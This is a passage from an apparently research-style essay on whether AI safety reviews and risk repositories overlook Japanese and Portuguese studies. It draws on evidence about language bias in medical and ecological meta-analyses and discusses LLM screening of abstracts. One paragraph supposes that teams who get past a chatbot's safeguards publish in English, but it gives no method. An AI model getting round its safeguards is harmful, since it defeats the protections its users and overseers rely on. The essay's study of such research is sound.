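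### Theses in Brazilian repositories

Assi (2026) tested 37 models, far more than the conference papers did, in *Automatic identification of bias in Large Language Models*, a master's thesis at the Federal University of São Carlos. Assi wrote 164 sentence templates in Portuguese about people of different races and genders and had the models complete them. Annotators labelled completed sentences as stereotyped or not, and Assi used the labels to train a classifier.

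The thesis ranks the models with the Elo system used in chess. A model gains points when it produces less stereotyped text than its opponent. Smaller open models tended to do better than larger commercial ones. Descriptions that combined race and gender led to the most stereotyped sentences. The classifier scored only 0.665 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so small differences in rank may mean little.

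Assi wrote the thesis in English, so a language limit would not exclude it, but the MIT AI Risk Repository's rule against theses would.

Seco (2024), a Portuguese-language dissertation at the Federal Rural University of Rio de Janeiro, examines ten models, some trained only on Portuguese, to see whether the gender mentioned in a prompt affects how toxic the continuation is. Brazil's national thesis library also lists it, as *Viés em geração de linguagem natural*. Sena and colleagues, who are also in Brazil, do not include it among the five earlier studies they name, although its subject is very close to theirs.

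Repositories also hold student work that a reviewer might reasonably leave out. Brito's *Geração de Dataset Sintético*, for example, describes a dataset for detecting prejudice in Portuguese text, but it is an undergraduate's final report on learning to work with language models.

A review team may not need to search every repository. Marlo Souza of the Federal University of Bahia co-wrote the papers by Sena and colleagues and by Melo and Souza, and sat on Assi's thesis examination committee. In a community this small, the team could learn a lot by emailing one or two people.

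### Which work reached the syntheses

The MIT repository includes none of the work described here. The UN panel's references, and the first 173 in the International AI Safety Report, include nothing in Japanese or Portuguese. That makes it possible to sort most of the work:

| Outcome | Work |
|---|---|
| Reached a synthesis | Two AfricaNLP papers in the UN panel's references |
| Reached one only through a later English paper | None confirmed |
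| Not found in any of the three | The Japanese extension of AnswerCarefully; the Portuguese work by Alves, Sena, Melo, Firmino, Seco, Brito and their co-authors |
| Unclear | AnswerCarefully's English papers, *Clustering Discourses*, Assi |

AnswerCarefully is the most likely candidate for the empty category. The UN panel or a later chapter of the International AI Safety Report might cite one of its English papers. The report's remaining references could also include some of the work listed as not found. Some of the work was too recent for the report to cite. Melo and Souza's paper, for example, came out two months after the 2026 edition.

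Translating all the Portuguese work would probably not have changed the table much. None of it mainly offers the broad classifications of risk that the MIT repository collects, and only Alves and colleagues' paper clearly fits the narrower scope of the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Language may matter more for the UN panel, whose remit is broad enough to include research on bias.

### The Brookings argument

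The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, published a series of commentaries in February 2025 arguing that AI safety is too Western. *A new writing series* (Okolo, 2025) introduces the authors, who write about Africa, Southeast Asia, Latin America, Oceania and the Caribbean, all parts of what Okolo calls the Global Majority.

Most of Okolo's specific evidence is about who takes part. She says that African researchers contribute less than 0.05% of publications at AI conferences, that critics have questioned how the AI safety summits chose participants, and that countries such as Laos and Myanmar are left out of discussions on governance. The conference figure depends on which venues are counted. In Silva and Oduro's collection of 69,290 papers from six years of leading conferences, 0.05% would be fewer than 35 papers. AfricaNLP alone published 58 papers in two years, though many of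 their authors work outside Africa.

Okolo also argues that leaving people out makes the field miss "crucial insights". Her best evidence is about the tests researchers use. She points out that TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether models repeat falsehoods, relies heavily on American knowledge, and that researchers have built tests for African languages, Indonesian and Quechua. AnswerCarefully supports her point, since a translated American test would be unlikely to ask about Japanese "special fraud". But a test can rely too heavily on American knowledge even if reviewers have read every relevant paper. Okolo does not name an overlooked study that would have changed a synthesis's conclusion.

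Parts of her account suggest that the research often doesn't exist yet. She describes technical safety research in Africa as still emerging and says even less is known about such work in the Caribbean. Where the research doesn't exist, a review team gains little by searching harder, and funding local researchers would do more good.

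## What medicine and ecology found when they added non-English studies

Nobody seems to have redone an AI safety synthesis with non-English work included to see whether its conclusions change, but researchers in medicine and ecology have run similar tests. Leaving out non-English studies rarely changed a conclusion in medicine, but in ecology it left gaps in the places and species covered and, in one case, reversed a result.

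### Which trials appear in English

German-speaking doctors might send striking results to international journals and disappointing ones to German journals. Egger, Zellweger-Zähner and colleagues (1997) tested this in *Language bias in randomised controlled trials published in English and German*, using 40 pairs of randomised controlled trials, in which researchers assign patients to treatments by chance. Each pair consisted of one trial published in German and one in English, with the same first author and published at about the same time.

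Sixty-two percent of the English reports found a statistically significant difference between the treatment and control groups, compared with 35% of the German ones. The trials were of similar quality, and a significant result was the only characteristic that predicted publication in English. But the sample is small. The reported odds ratio of 3.75 (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 11.3) is consistent with 15 pairs in which only the English trial had a significant result and 4 in which only the German one did, so the finding depends on about 19 pairs.

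If authors in other countries behaved the same way, reviews limited to English would make treatments look better than they are.

### Removing trials from medical reviews

A meta-analysis pools the results of several studies into one average. Researchers can measure how much a language limit distorts the result by removing the non-English trials and recalculating. Morrison, Polisena and colleagues (2012), in *The Effect of English-Language Restriction on Systematic Review-Based Meta-Analyses*, reviewed studies of this effect in conventional medicine. None had found a major difference, although including trials in other languages made the pooled results more precise.

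*English-Language Restriction When Conducting Systematic Review-based Meta-analyses*, an earlier report by the same group (Morrison, Moulton and colleagues, 2009), covers several studies, one of which recalculated 50 meta-analyses containing 600 trials. Trials in other languages made treatments look about 16% more beneficial than English trials did. This was the opposite of what Egger's German study implied, though he worked on both. Poorer methods may explain the larger benefits. Only 47% of the non-English trials used blinding (hiding who got which treatment), compared with 67% of the English ones, and unblinded trials tend to exaggerate benefits.

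Leaving out the non-English trials still made little difference on average, because they carried only 17.5% of the weight. The error is the share missed times the difference in results, so a 16% difference changes the pooled result by about 3% (0.175 × 0.16 ≈ 0.03). In 29 of the 50 meta-analyses, the pooled result changed by less than 5%. But in one it changed by 42%, so a small average change doesn't rule out a large error in a particular review.

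The non-English trials in this test were also mostly in Western European languages. Of the 115, 71 were in German or French and only 3 were in Chinese.

*Excluding non-English publications from evidence-syntheses did not change conclusions*, by Nussbaumer-Streit, Klerings and colleagues, is a more recent test on 59 randomly selected Cochrane reviews that had no language limit. The team removed every study whose only or main publication was not in English. This excluded 31 of the reviews' 1,281 studies (2%) and affected 40 of their main outcomes. Two outcomes changed in statistical significance, but those reviews' authors told the team they would have drawn the same conclusions with less certainty.

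So no conclusion changed, but only 16 of the 59 reviews lost any studies, so only those 16 could have changed. Zero changes in 16 reviews is compatible with a true rate as high as 21%. For all 59 reviews, the equivalent limit is 6%. (The chart on the team's poster shows 6%, but the text gives 0.6%, which looks like a misprint.) Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues warn that their result doesn't carry over to other topics, such as diagnostic tests or public health.

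A language limit therefore did little harm when the missing trials were few, mostly small, and about conventional treatments. Alternative medicine is the main exception. *How to conduct systematic reviews more expeditiously?* describes research in which a language limit left reviews of conventional treatments unchanged but substantially altered reviews of alternative ones. *Restricting evidence syntheses of interventions to English-language publications* (Dobrescu, Nussbaumer and colleagues, 2021) calls the limit a viable shortcut for "most medical topics". A summary of that review by the GRADE Working Group (2021) makes the same exception and suggests this may be because more research on alternative medicine is in other languages.

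Results can also vary within conventional medicine. *Language bias in orthodontic systematic reviews* tested 14 meta-analyses. Using only English studies substantially reduced the estimated effect in some of them, but the average difference between English and non-English studies was not statistically significant.

Some institutions now routinely limit the languages they search. Since September 2018, IQWiG, which assesses treatments for Germany's health system, has searched only for publications with full texts in English or German, according to *Searching for non-English literature may be unnecessary for German HTA Reports*.

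### Conservation studies in 16 languages

In *Tapping into non-English-language science for the conservation of global biodiversity*, Amano, Berdejo-Espinola and colleagues (2021) looked for studies that reviewers had missed, whereas the medical teams removed studies that reviewers had already found. Amano's team scanned the titles and abstracts of 419,679 papers from 326 journals, in 16 languages other than English, for tests of conservation measures such as reintroducing a species. Because they went through whole journals, their results didn't depend on search terms or on which journals Scopus lists.

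Amano and colleagues found 1,234 relevant non-English studies. An existing database that used the same criteria held 4,412 in English, so the new studies made up about 22% of the combined total. To see what the new studies added, they counted the species studied and the number of grid squares, each two degrees of latitude by two of longitude, with at least one study.

| | Added by non-English studies | Increase over English studies alone |
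|---|---|---|
| Map squares | 238 | 25% |
| Bird species | 217 | 32% |
| Mammal species | 64 | 9% |
| Amphibian species | 9 | 5% |

One of the Japanese studies, for example, reports that relocating endangered Blakiston's fish owls was effective. For threatened species, the gain was 23% for birds, 3% for mammals and zero for amphibians.

Studies in 10 of the 16 languages had weaker designs than the English ones, while those in Portuguese and Spanish were about as strong. A conservationist in a region with no English studies may therefore have to choose between weak local evidence and stronger evidence from elsewhere.

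The problem persists even as more scientists publish in English. Twelve languages had enough studies to show a trend. The yearly number of relevant studies per journal was rising in six of them, including Portuguese, Japanese and Chinese, and showed no clear decline in the others.

These figures measure coverage, though. A study of a new species can still reach the same conclusion as all the others, so finding out whether conclusions change requires comparing the results.

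### When Japanese studies reversed a result

Konno, Akasaka and colleagues (2020), in *Ignoring non‐English‐language studies may bias ecological meta‐analyses*, compared English-language and Japanese-language studies. They found 40 articles that contained ecological meta-analyses and had at least one author at a Japanese institution. Even in this group, 36 articles had included only English-language studies. Three had searched in both languages, and they contained four meta-analyses with enough data to compare.

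One review looked at what happens to wildlife when Japanese farmers abandon rice fields. The six English-language studies suggested that biodiversity increases on average, but the 25 Japanese-language studies suggested that it falls. All the studies together also suggested a fall, so an English-only review would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

The English and Japanese results differed because the studies covered different species. Almost all the data on plants, amphibians and fish, which abandonment affects most, came from Japanese papers. Once Konno and colleagues accounted for species group and landscape, the difference between the languages was no longer significant. The English studies may have been accurate about the species they covered.

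In the second meta-analysis, on how light affects the lifespan of leaves, English studies alone overstated the effect by 7%. This difference remained after the team allowed for plant family, country and method, so it may be closer to what Egger found, with researchers sending results that show larger effects to English journals. But the Japanese data came from only two studies. The other two meta-analyses, both on forest thinning, showed no significant difference between languages in the main comparison.

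Two out of four is a poor estimate of how often this happens in ecology, because teams are most likely to search in Japanese when they expect to find relevant studies. The statistical tests also treated several measurements from one study as if they were independent, which makes false positives more likely, as Konno and colleagues acknowledge.

### Why the two fields got different answers

The table below puts the main tests side by side. The first row is the study of 50 meta-analyses from Morrison's 2009 report.

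| Test | Evidence not in English | Effect of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| 50 medical meta-analyses | 17.5% of the weight, on average | Result changed by under 5% in 29 of them |
| Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues, 59 medical reviews | 2% of studies | No conclusion changed |
| Konno and colleagues, rice fields | 81% of measurements | Direction reversed |
| Konno and colleagues, leaf lifespan | 25% of measurements | Effect 7% too strong |
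| Amano and colleagues, conservation | 22% of studies | 238 of 1,190 map squares left with no study |

Part of the difference comes from how much research is published in languages other than English. Losing 2% of its studies is unlikely to change a review's findings much.

The effect of leaving out non-English studies also depends on the subject. A medical meta-analysis usually estimates the effect of one treatment on one species, under fairly standard conditions. A blood-pressure drug should work much the same in Munich as in Manchester, so a missed German trial will probably resemble the English-language ones. The effects of conservation measures depend on the place and the species. Researchers in Patagonia have tested whether guard dogs reduce conflict between farmers and wild cats, and even a large number of English-language studies from Scotland couldn't replace that test.

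The tests also measured different things. Nussbaumer-Streit's team could remove only studies that Cochrane's reviewers had found, so a trial in an unindexed Chinese journal could not affect the result. A medical version of Amano's search, in which people read local journals cover to cover, might find a larger gap than the removal tests did.

### Experts from 106 countries, sources in English

Ecologists have also tested whether a diverse group of authors brings in diverse sources. One might hope for this effect from the UN's AI panel and from the International AI Safety Report, which includes national nominees. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which writes UN-backed assessments of the state of nature, tells its experts to use sources in different languages.

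*Culturally diverse expert teams have yet to bring comprehensive linguistic diversity* (Lynch, Fernández-Llamazares and colleagues, 2021) examined eight of these assessments. The 927 experts had 106 nationalities between them, and most came from countries where English is not the main language. Yet 96.6% of the 22,778 references were in English. The share was 99.6% in the global assessment, and only 5 of the 3,368 references in the Asia and the Pacific assessment were in another language.

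Judging whether these shares are too high requires an outside benchmark. Amano, González-Varo and Sutherland (2016), in *Languages Are Still a Major Barrier to Global Science*, searched Google Scholar in 16 languages and found that 35.6% of 75,513 conservation documents from 2014 were not in English. Many of those documents may not have been good or relevant enough to cite. The 22% from the later conservation search is a fairer comparison because the team judged all the studies by the same criteria. It is still more than six times the non-English share in the IPBES assessments, although they cover much more than conservation measures.

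A later IPBES assessment, on how people value nature, tried harder. Its experts spoke 51 languages, and ten of its 29 literature reviews included languages other than English. But when Guibrunet, González-Jiménez and colleagues (2024), in *Geographic and epistemic pluralism in the sources of evidence*, checked a random sample of 1,682 cited documents, 96% were in English. Asking outsiders for material worked better than searching databases. A public call in the six official UN languages brought 420 contributions from 73 countries, and invited contributions provided a broad range of documents in other languages. (All the authors of this study had worked on the assessment.)

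This makes it seem less surprising that the UN AI panel's references are nearly all in English. The IPBES experience suggests that more time would help the panel only a little, and that asking people for specific documents before drafting would help more.

### Which kinds of AI safety evidence resemble which

Tests of one model's behaviour are the AI safety studies most like medical trials. If teams in Recife and Toronto send the same requests to the same version of a chatbot, they should get similar results whichever language they write their papers in. Missing one of those papers would mostly make a review's results slightly less precise.

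The comparison has limits because chatbot tests often lack the common standards that medical trials follow. Teams choose their own requests, settings and ways of grading answers, so a missed test could have different results from the others even if it covers the same model. Testing a model in another language makes the results even harder to predict, as the Bengali scores in Yong and colleagues' reanalysis illustrate.

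AI researchers may also choose which language to publish in based on their results, as the doctors in Egger's study did. A Brazilian team that gets past a famous chatbot's safeguards might publish in English because foreign readers will want the result, while a team that fails might present its work only in Brazil, in Portuguese. Reviews limited to English would then exaggerate how easily safeguards fail. Someone could test this by comparing the results in pairs of Portuguese and English papers by the same authors.

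Evidence on harms tied to a language or an institution, such as Japan's "special fraud" and Indonesia's electronic traffic tickets, is more like conservation evidence. English papers on phishing can't show whether a chatbot would write a convincing script for a caller pretending to be someone's grandson in Osaka. The rice-field result suggests that an average over such harms could be wrong for the cases the English studies leave out, even if all those studies are correct.

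The size of the gap in a catalogue of risks depends on how finely the catalogue divides them, just as the count of map squares depends on their size. Amano and colleagues point out that smaller squares could have given a figure above 25%. The MIT AI Risk Repository's 24 subdomains are very broad, and its first 43 frameworks had already covered all but one. A finer classification would probably show more gaps, and more of them might be filled only by non-English documents. A list of broad headings is enough for some ministers, but an engineer designing tests for a particular kind of fraud needs the finer detail.

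Incident databases are more like the species counts, because each incident is separate.

### What it costs to include other languages

The MIT repository's team gave cost as the reason for its English-only rule, and Amano's search did take a lot of work. Amano's team trained 38 native speakers to do it, using written guidance and a practice set of 51 English papers. On average, they scanned 340 papers for every relevant one. The team had also planned to include Dutch and Swedish but couldn't find native speakers willing to help.

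Most reviewers who translate studies have relied on human translators. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 2,271 reviews from Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration and an environmental equivalent. About a quarter included non-English studies and translated them. Of these, 482 used human translators and 93 reported using electronic tools.

Language models have made non-English studies much easier to read. *Evidence for Electrocardiographic Patterns Identifying Acute Coronary Occlusion*, a review about diagnosing heart attacks, used Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to produce separate translations of five papers. The reviewers compared the translations, found no differences that would affect the data they needed, and included three of the papers. But two models from the same company could make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than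 a check by someone who reads the language.

Amano and colleagues recommended such a check in 2021 because even a few serious errors could matter in a review. Translation has improved since then, but ambiguous words such as *anquan* still need care.

Screening by AI could save more work than translation, but only if the model is good at rejecting irrelevant papers. In *Large language models streamline automated systematic review* (2025), most models correctly kept more than 80% of the relevant abstracts but correctly rejected only about 30% of the irrelevant ones. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* also found that small models rarely lose relevant papers but let through many irrelevant ones. Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, did better by training a small model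 on decisions that people had made for the same review. It kept 91% of the relevant papers and rejected 86% of the irrelevant ones. (The 8,277 papers in this test may have included some that the model had trained on, which would flatter the result.)

Applying these rates to Amano's search gives a sense of the savings:

| | Papers left for people to check | Relevant studies lost, out of 1,234 |
|---|---|---|
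| No AI screening | 419,679 | 0 |
| Keeps 80% of relevant papers, rejects 30% of irrelevant ones | About 294,000 | About 247 |
| Keeps 91% of relevant papers, rejects 86% of irrelevant ones | About 58,000 | About 109 |

The better model would cut the work by 86% but miss about 9% of the studies. Many teams would accept that if the alternative were to search only in English.

The calculation assumes that the model works equally well in all 16 languages, and an overall accuracy figure can't show that. Suppose 2% of the relevant papers in a review are not in English and the model rejects all of them. If it keeps 91% of the others, it still keeps 89% of all relevant papers, and the team would probably not notice the problem.

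Accuracy figures for non-English records alone are harder to find. In March 2025 the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) still listed as an open question whether translation models were reliable enough for screening abstracts. PIK's *Automated text translation* (2025) proposes having some people judge each paper in its original language and others judge an English translation, then comparing their decisions. A team could run the same test on a few hundred AI safety abstracts from Japanese and Brazilian conferences.

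Cheaper translation also makes Amano's method practical for smaller teams. A safety team could download a year of proceedings from SOL or from Japan's Association for Natural Language Processing, translate every title and abstract, and screen them all without a search string. The team would still need to know which proceedings to download, and someone who reads the language would have to check a sample of the rejected papers.
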